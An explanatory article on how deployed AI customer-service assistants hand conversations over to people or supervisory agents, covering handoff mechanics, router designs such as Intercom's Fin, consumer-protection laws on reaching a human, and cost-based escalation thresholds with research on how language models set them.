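# Escalation in deployed AI assistants: handing over to people or supervisory agents, and how to measure it

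## What escalation is and where it sits in a deployed assistant

Many companies now use AI assistants to serve their customers. These assistants run on large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. An assistant answers questions, looks up orders and sometimes takes actions such as issuing a refund. Some conversations need more than the assistant can do or the company allows it to do. Escalation means passing such a conversation, or a task or single decision within it, to a person or to a second AI system with more authority or ability.

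The handoff is the moment at which the receiver takes over, and the technical means by which it happens. A human operator is a person who receives an escalated case, though some AI companies use "operator" for the business that deploys the model. Call centres have long used "agent" for a member of staff, and Microsoft calls software "agents" and people "live agents". A supervisory agent is an AI system that reviews, approves or takes over the work of another AI system. A component's name doesn't determine whether it is one. *ShopEase* (2026) describes a small research system for customer support in which a "Supervisor Agent" coordinates the workflow by carrying information from each stage to the next, and a separate "Escalation Agent" sends difficult cases to people.

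Escalation is an ordinary part of running these systems at scale. At Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, the AI handles customers' queries on its own and hands over to people when its confidence is low. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) lists this handoff among the things that set customer support apart from other uses of AI agents, because a customer's satisfaction reflects the whole journey, including the part after the AI hands over.

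### Transfer, question, approval, referral

Suppose a hotel has charged a guest twice for one booking, and the guest opens the chat on the hotel's website. The assistant could bring in a person in several ways, most of which are called "escalation."

The simplest form of escalation is a transfer. Someone from the payments team takes over the chat with the guest and becomes responsible for solving the problem.

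The assistant may instead need only one fact, such as whether the guest stayed an extra night. It can ask the front desk without telling the customer, wait for the answer, and then carry on. Microsoft offers this as "request for information". An automated workflow pauses, emails a form to people its designer has chosen, and resumes automatically when one of them replies. In an insurance claim, for instance, an assessor might supply a repair estimate before the automated processing continues.

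An approval is narrower still, because the reviewer rules on one action and doesn't speak to the customer. For example, the assistant has worked out that the hotel owes a refund, but the hotel's rules require someone to agree before the assistant issues it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of cancelling an order. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval, and when the model calls the tool, the software pauses the run and saves its state. A person or an automatic policy then approves or rejects the action, and the same run resumes where it stopped, even if the decision takes a long time.

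All of these hand over the whole conversation, part of the task or a decision, whereas a referral hands over nothing. If the assistant tells the guest to phone the hotel, nobody there receives a case and the guest has to start again.

Giving a user contact details is a referral, not an escalation, though software can label it an escalation. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, a built-in topic named "Escalate" runs when a user asks for a person. By default it only displays a message, which the builder can edit to include a support link or an email address. The conversation reaches a person only if the topic also contains a "Transfer conversation" step, which the builder has to add. A hotel could therefore truthfully report that its assistant has an escalation feature even if the assistant never transfers a guest to a person.

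*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a method for checking conversations against written policies, draws the line in the same place. It counts a conversation as escalated only when the assistant's final reply connects the user with a human. One of the checks in its program accepts a live transfer, a statement that a person will be in touch, or a support ticket that a human specialist will handle. It rejects a phone number, an email address or a general support page. Because a ticket counts, a handoff can be slow and can happen outside the chat window, as long as someone at the company eventually has the case.

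### The path of a conversation

The double charge case begins when the guest writes that a card statement shows €180 twice for a single night. The assistant looks up the booking and finds one reservation and two payments.

At each turn, an escalation router decides whether the assistant should answer, offer to connect the user with a person, or hand the conversation over. The router can be a separate model, a list of rules, or just a line in the assistant's instructions. For example, if a user wants a payment reversed and the assistant can see payments but cannot reverse them, the router hands the conversation over.

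The conversation then joins a queue until a suitable person is free. Microsoft's *Configure handoff to any generic engagement hub* describes one common arrangement, built around an engagement hub, the software in which support staff answer chats. The guest's messages go to the hub from the beginning, and a connecting program relays them to the AI. When the handoff starts, the AI's side sends a signal with the conversation so far, and the connecting program routes the chat to an available person with the right skills. The guest stays in the same window throughout. Besides the transcript, Copilot Studio can pass along the last topic, the customer's own phrases, the language and a private note to the person taking over. For the hotel, a note reading "one booking, two charges, wants one refunded" might save the guest from explaining the problem again.

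The receiver, in this case a human operator, then reads the note, confirms that the second charge is a real payment and not a temporary hold on the card, and reverses it. A supervisory agent with authority over refunds could be the receiver instead.

The outcome is whatever is true at the end, in this case whether the guest has the €180 back. Neither a polite closing message nor a handoff is an outcome. After a handoff, the guest may give up in the queue and close the window. The log would then show an escalation even though nobody had solved the problem.

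The path can also loop. The operator might return the chat to the assistant to send a corrected invoice. Or the refund might not appear, and the guest might come back four days later and start over with an assistant that may have no record of the first conversation.

### Single-turn scoring

The simplest tests that developers run before releasing an assistant cover only the first reply on this path. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a single-turn evaluation as a prompt, a response and grading logic. This was the main method for earlier language models, and multi-turn evaluations have since become more common. A single-turn test for the hotel might pair the message "You charged me twice for one booking, please fix it" with a rubric that gives one point each for acknowledging the problem, not asking the guest to repeat anything, and stating the refund policy correctly.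 A reply that apologises and explains that the hotel returns duplicate payments within five working days scores three out of three. A reply that says only "I'm connecting you with our payments team" scores one. Because the grade doesn't cover anything that happens after the reply, this kind of test is a poor fit for escalation in particular.

### From call centres to predicted handoffs

Telephone staff transferred callers well before chatbots existed. Automatic call distributors, which assign incoming calls to staff by set rules, appeared in the 1950s. Call centres also began to distinguish an announced transfer, in which the first person tells the second that a call is coming, from a blind transfer, in which the call arrives without warning. Later, automated menus answered the phone and usually let the caller dial 0 for a person. In each case, a person, either the caller or a member of staff,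 decided when to transfer the call.

AT&T tried handing part of that decision to software. Its How May I Help You system asked callers that question and sorted their answers into 14 kinds of request, plus an "other" category that went to a person. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) used 4,692 dialogues from trials on live calls in 2000 or earlier. During the trials, a member of staff monitored every call and could step in. The researchers counted a call as problematic if the caller hung up, the monitor took over, or the system completed the wrong task, such as taking down details for a third-party call when the caller wanted to know how much a bill was. They then trained a program to spot such calls early, and it was right 69.6% of the time after one exchange and 80.3% after two. Early warning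 mattered because 97% of the calls lasted five exchanges or fewer.

Text chatbots were cruder at first. ELIZA, from 1966, looked for keywords in what the user typed and returned a prepared response, and many later bots worked in much the same way. Such a bot can hand over only under conditions its author specified, such as a menu choice or a set keyword. In the recorded chats behind the study discussed next, a shopping bot still tells a confused customer to type "manual" if the problem persists.

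That research, from Alibaba and several universities, named the problem "machine-human chatting handoff". In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a model to label each message in a conversation "normal" or "transferable" without using later messages. Messages from either side could be labelled transferable. The training data were 7,500 customer-service dialogues about clothing and makeup from the shopping site Taobao. Expert annotators marked a message as transferable if the customer asked for a person, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes if either party repeated itself. The model used similar cues, comparing each message with earlier ones to detect repetition, estimating its emotional tone, and accounting for signs of difficulty such as length and rare words.

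One test conversation shows how this could help. A customer asks several times how a buy-two-get-one-free offer works, and the bot replies with a long text about sales rules. The customer says they don't understand how to order, receives the advice about typing "manual", and finally writes "Is any human here?" The new model flagged the long text, five messages before the customer asked for a human. The strongest earlier method on the clothing data first flagged the "manual" message.

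Across the clothing dialogues the model reached an F1 score of 67.2, against 61.8 for the best alternative. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and combines two things: how many of the flagged messages deserved it, and how many of the deserving messages the model flagged.) But F1 treats a handoff one message early as a complete miss, which is harsh. So Liu and colleagues devised a more forgiving measure, Golden Transfer within Tolerance. If a predicted handoff falls Δ messages from the nearest correct one, and early and late errors count equally, it earns

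exp(−Δ² / 2T²)

where T is the tolerance, set at 1, 2 or 3. A handoff one message early therefore earns 0.61, 0.88 or 0.95. A further setting makes lateness cost more than earliness, or the reverse, because an early handoff uses up staff time and a late one uses up the customer's patience.

The measure averages over the handoffs a model predicts and ignores the ones it misses, so a model that flagged only "Is any human here?" in the conversation above would get a perfect score. The labels are also limited because the annotators read chats in which no human operator took part. They could judge that a person ought to step in, but could not tell whether a person would have solved the problem. They also applied the label so freely that more than nine in ten dialogues contain at least one transferable message. The labels are probably best read as a record of moments when a person might have helped,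 not as an estimate of how many chats a company should escalate.

A year later, some of the same researchers added a second target. In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained one model to predict both the handoff labels and the customer's satisfaction rating for the whole conversation (unsatisfied, met or well satisfied). They reasoned that the two share a cause. A bad answer about shipping annoys the customer, which is a reason to bring in a person and, if nobody does, lowers the final rating. Learning to predict the rating should therefore help a model recognize when to hand over, and learning when to hand over should help it predict the rating. The ratings came from the customers themselves, while annotators supplied the handoff labels.

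The F1 score for handoffs rose modestly, from the 2020 model's 66.7 to 69.2 on 10,000 clothing dialogues and from 61.1 to 65.9 on 3,540 makeup dialogues. When the researchers stopped the two halves of the model from exchanging information, the scores fell to 65.6 and 62.0, so the link between the two targets seems to account for most of the improvement.

They also found that conversations with a late handoff point tended to get lower ratings. The handoff points are again the annotators' labels, and a customer with a harder problem might well both talk for longer and leave less satisfied, so the data can't establish that earlier handoffs make customers happier.

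Neither model accounted for the cost of an operator's time. Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to existing methods in *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, and built an add-on that includes labour cost and the user's state in the prediction.

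## Signals and rules that trigger a handoff

The Taobao models learned when to hand over from thousands of dialogues that annotators had marked. A developer can start with something much simpler, a short list of situations in which the assistant should bring in a person. Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent*, a guide for developers who connect AI agents to phone lines and text messages, suggests four. The customer asks for a person, the assistant has failed twice to solve the problem, the conversation involves a billing dispute or account security, or the customer is frustrated. Two other signals are common: the assistant has low confidence in its answer, or it lacks the authority to do what the customer needs. (Signs that a user may be in danger need triggers of their own.)

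### How each signal fails

An explicit request for a person is the clearest signal. Customers used to make it by pressing a button. Yarullin (2025) reports in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* that most escalations at Intercom, which sells other companies an AI customer-service agent called Fin, now begin with an ordinary sentence. Sentences are harder to interpret, since a hotel guest who types "agent" may want a member of staff or may mean the travel agent who made the booking. According to its documentation, Fin hands the customer over immediately after a clear request, but first offers a handoff if the customer types only "agent" or "support", or asks for a person straight after Fin introduces itself. Making an offer first in this last case is reasonable if the guest only wants to know when breakfast starts, but it makes guests who do want a person ask twice.

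Rules that wait for repeated failure may trigger too late for many customers. Twilio's sample instruction allows two attempts, and Fin offers a person when customers repeat themselves across three turns. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in live use, and the 200 conversations in its final test set averaged 3.16 turns. A three-turn rule would apply at about the time the typical customer leaves, and someone who gives up after one bad answer would never trigger it. The assistant also has to recognize that an attempt failed, so a wrong answer won't count if the assistant treats the matter as closed.

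A company usually knows which subjects it wants people to handle, but a list of topics can still hand off requests unnecessarily or miss ones that need a person. A rule that covers billing could hand off a guest who only wants a copy of a bill. A rule that covers security could miss "I never booked this room", which may mean a stolen card but doesn't mention security. Yarullin gives an example of a guideline that sends any question about a specific order to a person, so a customer who only wants the status of order #12345 goes straight to staff. The software has followed the guideline correctly, but the guideline is too broad if the assistant could have looked up the order.

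Fin also has stricter "escalation rules", which match data fields such as the type of issue or an order total above some limit. According to Intercom, when a rule matches, Fin hands over without generating an answer. If the software mislabels the issue, Fin may therefore hand over a question it could have answered.

Anger is a poor guide to whether a customer needs a person. A guest who is furious about a late refund may only need its arrival date, which the assistant can supply. Another guest may need a person but calmly mention that a stranger's name is on the booking. One sample guideline in Fin's documentation tells Fin to escalate immediately at words like "ridiculous", but the same page advises against generic instructions to escalate when the customer is upset, unless a handoff is always the right outcome. If rude customers reach staff sooner, some customers will also probably learn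 to be rude.

Handing over when confidence is low, as Nubank does, depends on calibration, which is how well a system's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated assistant is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. Many assistants start by searching a library of help articles, and a developer may mistakenly treat the best match's search score as confidence in the answer. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of search on 309 customer questions. The right article was in the top 50 results for 97% of them, but it was in first place for only 56%, even after a second model had re-sorted the results. A language model that then read the top 20 articles picked the right one 81% of the time. So the assistant often got the answer right when the first search result was wrong, and a company that relied on the search score might have handed over many of those questions unnecessarily.

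Missing authority should be the easiest signal to detect because the developer knows which tools the assistant has, although a tool can still break in the middle of a conversation. Fin's reports list "Custom tool error" as one of 15 possible reasons for an escalation. Some limits don't involve tools. Fin refuses to give personalised medical, legal or financial advice, and businesses cannot turn this off. Its documentation recommends that a seller of health supplements, for example, write a guideline sending dosage questions directly to a person, but the customer gets only a refusal if nobody is online.

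Instead of answering or handing over immediately, Fin can offer to transfer the customer to a person. According to the documentation, most customers accept this offer even when Fin could have solved the problem, though it gives no figure. Fin makes the offer only once per conversation, so a customer who declines it and later gets stuck has to ask for a person.

### Inside Fin's router

At each turn, Fin's escalation router decides whether to escalate, offer the customer a person or answer. It bases this decision on the conversation so far and any guidelines the business has written in plain language, such as an instruction to escalate when a customer is angry about billing. If a guideline triggers the handoff, the router also cites it so that the business can trace the cause.

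Intercom's first version had a large language model do the whole job, returning a decision, a reason and a list of matching guidelines. Fixed code around it prevented some obvious mistakes, such as offering a person twice in a row, or escalating on the customer's first message when no guideline explicitly allowed it. According to Yarullin, this worked well but was slow and gave Intercom too little control over decision thresholds. Engineers can set a threshold if a model outputs a probability, such as 0.62, but not if it only replies "escalate".

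The engineers first tried smaller language models, versions of Gemma and Qwen, which they trained on 100,000 examples in several languages, using the large model's outputs as labels. These models reached 97% accuracy on the escalation decision. The engineers then tried an encoder, a type of model that turns text into numbers for classification and is fast because it doesn't generate text. On English conversations without guidelines, the encoder was 98% accurate, and Yarullin writes that it often made better decisions than the large model. However, guidelines already applied to 75% of Fin's traffic, and this encoder could not cite them.

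The final design uses an encoder called ModernBERT with three output heads, small final layers that each make a different prediction from the encoder's output. One head gives probabilities for the three choices, and another gives probabilities for eight possible reasons. The third scores each guideline separately from 0 to 1, because a message can match several guidelines or none.

Citing a guideline works as follows. The router feeds the guidelines into the encoder together with the conversation. For each token (a word or part of a word) at position t, the encoder produces a list of numbers, h_t, that depends on the surrounding text as well as on the token. If a guideline runs from position "start" up to but not including position "end", the router averages the numbers for its tokens:

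h_guideline = (1 / (end − start)) × Σ h_t, with t running from start to end − 1

It then turns the average into a probability:

P(guideline is cited) = σ(W·h_guideline + b)

Here W and b are values that the model learns in training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the hotel's guideline is "Hand over if a guest reports a duplicate charge". The model computes different numbers for those words when the guest has just mentioned two payments of €180 than when the guest has asked about parking, and the head learns to detect the difference. Because the router scores a guideline's wording rather than its place in a fixed list, a business should be able to add a guideline without waiting for Intercom to retrain the model.

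Intercom trained all three heads together on 4 million examples by minimising the sum of their errors. On the evaluation data, the decision was right 97.4% of the time and the reason 97%. For citations, Yarullin reports an AUC of 98.7%, roughly the chance that the model scores an applicable guideline higher than an inapplicable one.

In production, the encoder handles 90% of cases, and a large language model handles the rest, which are mostly very long or complicated. Intercom then ran an A/B test, which splits live conversations at random between two versions of a system. The share of conversations that Fin resolved rose (p < 0.01), and so did the share with a confirmed, or "hard", resolution. The router detected escalations half a second sooner, and the cost of each resolution fell by about 3%. Yarullin does not say how much resolutions rose.

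### What 98% accuracy means

For the first small models, accuracy meant agreement with the large language model that had supplied the labels, so it measured imitation. Suppose the large model makes the right decision in 90% of cases, and a smaller one agrees with it in 97%. The smaller model could be right in as few as 87% of cases or as many as 93%, depending on which model is right when they disagree. Its score would be 97% either way, and that score falls whenever the smaller model corrects one of the large model's mistakes.

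So the claim that the encoder often beat its teacher has to be tested another way. Intercom's engineers sensibly examined conversations on which the custom model and the older production model disagreed, but Yarullin doesn't report how often each was right, or who or what labelled the 4 million examples and the evaluation data. The 97.4% figure is a fairly direct measure of quality if people did the labelling, but it is again at least partly a measure of imitation if a language model did.

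The accuracy of more than 98% also applies only to the 90% of cases that the encoder keeps. The post gives no accuracy for the cases the encoder passes on, which are the most likely to go wrong.

A router can also have high accuracy while missing many needed handoffs, which are the mistakes that matter most. Suppose five turns in every hundred call for a handoff. A router that never hands over would be 95% accurate, and one that is 98% accurate could still miss two of the five, or 40% of the needed handoffs. Yarullin says that adjusting the thresholds reduced such misses, but not by how much. Errors also add up over a conversation because the router makes a new decision at every turn. If it is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, nearly one in ten five-turn conversations will contain at least one wrong decision. The true share may be lower, since real mistakes probably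 cluster in difficult conversations, but it is more useful to a support manager than accuracy per turn.

The A/B test is better evidence because it measured outcomes in live conversations rather than agreement with labels. But a router can raise the share of conversations Fin resolves by handing over fewer of them. The rise in confirmed resolutions makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. Data on what happened to customers whom the old router would have handed over but the new one kept would help test this.

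Intercom has since announced, in *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (February 2026), that Fin would more reliably follow guidelines against escalating. According to the current documentation, though, Fin may not always obey such a guideline when a customer clearly asks for a person. In October the company extended escalation rules to phone calls. Rules that businesses wrote before then cover only chat and email until someone changes them, so the same complaint might reach a person in a chat but stay with Fin on the phone. When developers request single answers through Fin's programming interface, Intercom notes, Fin doesn't decide for itself to hand over, although the business's fixed rules can still match.

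### Prompts, routers and fixed code

Training a router takes a lot of data, but a developer can add most of the signals above to an assistant's instructions in an afternoon. In Twilio's approach, the developer gives the language model a handoff tool, a function it can call just as it might call one to look up an order. The developer also puts the four triggers in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation. When the model judges that a trigger applies, it calls the tool with a short reason, and Twilio's software starts the transfer.

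Anyone who can write a sentence can change this design, which is a big advantage for a small company. Its weakness is that every handoff depends on one model interpreting its instructions correctly while also trying to help the customer. The model has to work out from the transcript whether it has made two attempts. There is no probability threshold that a developer could adjust, and in the basic setup no separate code forces a handoff that the model has missed. Twilio suggests contacting the assistant, asking for a person and confirming that it calls the tool, but this tests only the most obvious of the four triggers. A developer would learn more from a long conversation in which the assistant politely fails to help and the customer never asks for a person.

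Fin's router moves the handoff decision to a separate model that does nothing else. Engineers can then measure and adjust the decision without changing the part that writes replies. They need training data, though, and have to check its labels.

Wu and colleagues describe a system from a company in Shenzhen in which language models propose a handoff and ordinary code decides whether it happens. A first model reads the customer's message and assigns it to one of seven kinds of request. It can also signal that the customer may need a person. In most cases, the system then gathers relevant help articles and business rules, and a second model chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand over.

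Meanwhile the code keeps a record that carries over from turn to turn. In simplified form, the update is

M_next = F(M, r, a, s)

where M is the current record, r is the first model's signal, a is the action that the second model chose, and s is the kind of request. The record counts clarifying questions and requests for a person, and fixed rules use those counts. This suits tasks such as limiting how many times the assistant may ask for more details. A language model might ask for the booking number a fourth time, but a counter set to three will stop it.

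The same mechanism could make it harder to reach a person. Wu and colleagues call the handoff a "state-qualified outcome", which means that a single message asking for a person may not be enough. They treat the thresholds as settings for each deployment and do not publish them. The counts also reset when the subject changes, so that details of one problem don't carry over to the next. A guest who asks about a refund, then the invoice, then the refund again might therefore start from zero each time, even though the guest sees one long failure.

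There is little evidence on whether fixed code makes better handoff decisions. Reviewers judged 89.52% of a sample of live conversations correct under the new system and 79.00% under the older one, which only searched for articles and wrote answers from them. But the two systems differ in many ways besides the counters. Wu and colleagues say they have not yet comprehensively labelled whether the system chose the right action. Their review process also turns staff corrections into training material more readily for answers than for handoffs, which they leave mainly to policy.

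In practice the designs overlap. Fin's trained router works within fixed limits, such as one offer per conversation, and alongside rules that apply regardless of its output. A developer following Twilio's guide could add a counter in a few lines of code. For an explicit request such as "I want to talk to a person", a direct rule seems hard to improve on, because the customer has already said what they want. A trained model is more useful for detecting anger and repeated failure, which are matters of degree.

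### When the customer has a right to a person

Customers want to be able to reach a person even if they like the assistant. Davison (2026), in *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*, reports a survey of 3,566 customers that the research firm Gartner conducted in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made dealing with companies easier, and 87% said it was essential for companies that use it to offer a way to reach a human agent. When Gartner asked people who were unwilling to use AI for support what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a person if necessary. These answers don't show how many customers would actually switch, but they suggest that hiding the option deters some from trying the assistant.

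Lawmakers have begun to make honoring that wish a legal duty, though the European Union has no general right to reach a person that covers all sectors. Its Consumer Rights Directive requires online traders to tell consumers how to contact them quickly and communicate with them efficiently. A German consumer association sued Amazon under these rules, arguing that the company had not clearly given its telephone and fax numbers and that customers had to take too many steps to get a call back. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *An e-commerce platform such as Amazon is not obliged in all cases* (2019) that traders need not provide a telephone line in every case. They may instead use other means, such as contact forms, instant messaging or callbacks, as long as these allow direct and efficient communication and customers can easily find out about them. National courts decide whether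 a company meets that standard.

Companies now look to this judgment for guidance on chatbots, although the Court's summary does not mention them. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, published by Unless, a company that sells support software, argues that a chatbot can meet the standard if it is quick, efficient and easy to find, and that the danger is a chatbot customers can't get past. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy takes a stricter view, that chatbots can supplement human contact but can't replace it. The stricter reading is probably safer for companies, because an assistant that customers can't get past would have to communicate efficiently about every problem they bring, including the ones it can't solve.

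The rules for financial services are more explicit. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which member states have had to apply since June 2026, covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance. If the trader uses online tools such as chatbots, the consumer can insist on human intervention before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. Spain's Law 10/2025 applies beyond finance, to large companies and suppliers of basic services. It bars them from relying on automated systems alone to serve customers and gives them until late December 2026 to adapt. The planned Digital Fairness Act could create a wider EU right, but according to Unless, the European Commission had not published its proposal by mid-October 2026.

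From 1 January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 1609 will apply to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their websites must let customers request a human agent during business hours, according to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment within one business day. Local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, according to an Ars Technica report cited in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

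An earlier, stricter version of the bill gave companies five minutes and capped total time on hold at ten. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that such limits were too rigid. A company that staffs for an average afternoon would struggle to meet a five-minute limit after a storm cancels hundreds of flights. The final text deals with much of this problem by allowing a longer wait and offering appointments, though a next-day appointment does little for a customer with an urgent problem, such as being locked out of a hotel room.

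New York City's consumer protection department published draft rules on 20 October 2026 that target what the city calls "doom loops". The draft would bar businesses from repeatedly sending customers to menus that don't answer their questions (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The city describes the proposal as the first of its kind in the country, though California's governor had signed AB 1609 about three weeks earlier.

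Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, sets out how a draft rule would give customers a route to a person. A business that offers no such route would be presumed to be breaking the rule unless it showed otherwise. In the draft's model, the customer takes a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", to join a queue and get an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the business may offer one of seven alternatives, among them an email address and a callback with a stated time for the answer. Some of these, such as the email address, are only referrals.

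The two approaches also cover different systems. New York's draft includes traditional phone menus, while California's law applies to companies with a "customer service chatbot". *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language, so a recorded menu with numbered options would presumably not qualify.

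These laws change how router builders have to treat an explicit request. Software can weigh anger or repetition against other evidence, but in California a customer's request will start a 15-minute time limit. Fin answers some early requests with an offer, which is probably still acceptable because the customer can accept it in a few seconds. A guideline never to escalate would be much harder to defend, and so would a counter that ignores the first few requests. A visible button also gives the company a clear record of when the customer asked, while a typed request does so only if the router recognises it.

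A rule can also determine who must receive the handoff. In the bill as the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it, a customer service agent is a "natural person" who works for or represents the business. A company could still pass a difficult case to a supervisory AI agent with full authority over refunds, which might settle it in seconds, but the company would still have to provide a human if the customer had asked for one.

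## When escalating is worth its cost

Intercom's engineers built a router with adjustable thresholds, but they still had to decide where to set them. Unless the law or the customer's own request determines whether to escalate, the right setting depends mainly on the burden of having someone else take the case and the harm a mistake would do if the assistant carried on alone.

### The break-even point

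Suppose the hotel's assistant concludes that the second of the guest's two payments is only a temporary hold, which the bank will release in a few days. The probability that this is right is 0.85. If the assistant tells the guest so and is wrong, the guest will contact the hotel again, angrier, and may dispute the charge with the bank. Say that costs $60, while having an operator check the payment first costs $6.

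DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, derive the best policy from these two numbers, a labour cost c_l and an error cost c_w. Escalating always costs c_l. Carrying on costs nothing if the assistant is right and c_w if it is wrong, so with a probability p of being right the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. The assistant should escalate when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

or, rearranged, when

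p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. For the hotel it is 1 − 6/60 = 0.90. This case is at 0.85, below the threshold, so the assistant should hand over. The expected cost of an error if it carries on is 0.15 × $60 = $9, while the operator costs $6.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a mistake about breakfast times costs $12, the threshold for that question is 0.50, and if a mistake about a stolen card costs $600, the threshold is 0.99. A company that uses one threshold for every subject will therefore have the wrong threshold for many of them.

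*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on programs that may decline to classify something. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the program should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c.

In practice the assistant has only an estimate of p. If it is overconfident by 0.08, it will put the guest's case at 0.93, above the threshold, and answer. The hotel then saves $6 but takes on an expected cost of $9, losing $3 on average. The assistant will also wrongly answer every other case whose true probability lies between 0.82 and 0.90. An assistant that is underconfident by 0.08 will instead escalate cases between 0.90 and 0.98 that it should answer. At the top of that range, the hotel pays $6 to avoid an expected cost of $1.20. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either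 direction raises costs, and that a larger bias raises them more. Which direction is worse for a particular company depends on how many of its cases fall in each range. If most questions are easy, underconfidence could be more expensive.

### Do language models follow the rule?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on recorded human decisions. The models had to predict, for example, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would prefer.

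Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. The prompt usually included a "signal", a sentence about how well a simple statistical rule predicts such cases (for example, that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan). In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The researchers compared cases with stronger and weaker signals to see how much certainty each model needed before acting. They fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

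The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But the break-even formula also gives the cost ratio that would justify a given threshold. A threshold of 0.90, for example, makes sense if an error costs ten times as much as an escalation. The last column below gives this ratio for each model.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, as a multiple of the cost of escalating |
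|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stayed above 50% even where the signal indicated complete accuracy, which no ratio of costs can justify. These figures are rough, because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, so a straight line fits them badly. The differences between models are still large, and model size doesn't explain them. The bigger Qwen model was much more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If a hotel replaced one model with another from the same family, its escalation rate could change sharply even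 if its instructions stayed the same.

The researchers removed the signal to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of the time both without the signal and when the signal indicated 88% accuracy, they took 88% as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low for some loan decisions and 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect, so a model might escalate more without a signal simply because it has less information, and the calculation would count that as low confidence.

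The researchers then tried to move the thresholds by telling models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They measured how often each model made the lower-cost choice. Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs barely raised its score, from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length before answering didn't help either (61.9%), but doing both raised the score to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini, whose reasoning users can reduce but not switch off, improved from 64.7% to 75.8% when told the costs, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned more. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition.

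Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model then made the right choice every time in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It did equally well on the film data, which the researchers had left out of its training.

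Those scores are weak evidence of whether the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. When the researchers removed the signal from the hotel and loan cases, the model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and applied the same arithmetic to it. It still made the right choice about 84% of the time, but mainly because the exact figure doesn't matter at many cost ratios. If an error costs 50 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 98% and any figure in that range leads to a handoff. At a ratio of four, where the exact figure does matter, the share of correct choices fell to between 48% and 68%. The training had taught the model to do the calculation, which a few lines of code could also do, but had not improved its poor estimate of p.

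A customer-service chat rarely includes a statement of how accurate the assistant is likely to be, so a deployed router has to work out p itself. The study also covers only predictions with two possible answers, while real cases can end in a refund, a partial refund, a question or several other outcomes. No live human received the escalated cases, and the calculations assume that escalating always produces a correct decision at a fixed cost, which real operators can't guarantee.

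### When the operator can be wrong

If operators make mistakes at a rate h, escalating costs c_l plus h × c_w, and the threshold becomes

1 − h − c_l/c_w

If the operator is wrong 3% of the time, the hotel's threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The guest's case should still go to a person, because escalating has an expected cost of $7.80, compared with $9 for letting the assistant answer. If the operator is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.80 and the expected cost of escalating rises to $12, so the assistant should answer the guest itself. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives an equivalent formula for a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one, so the same calculation applies to a supervisory agent.

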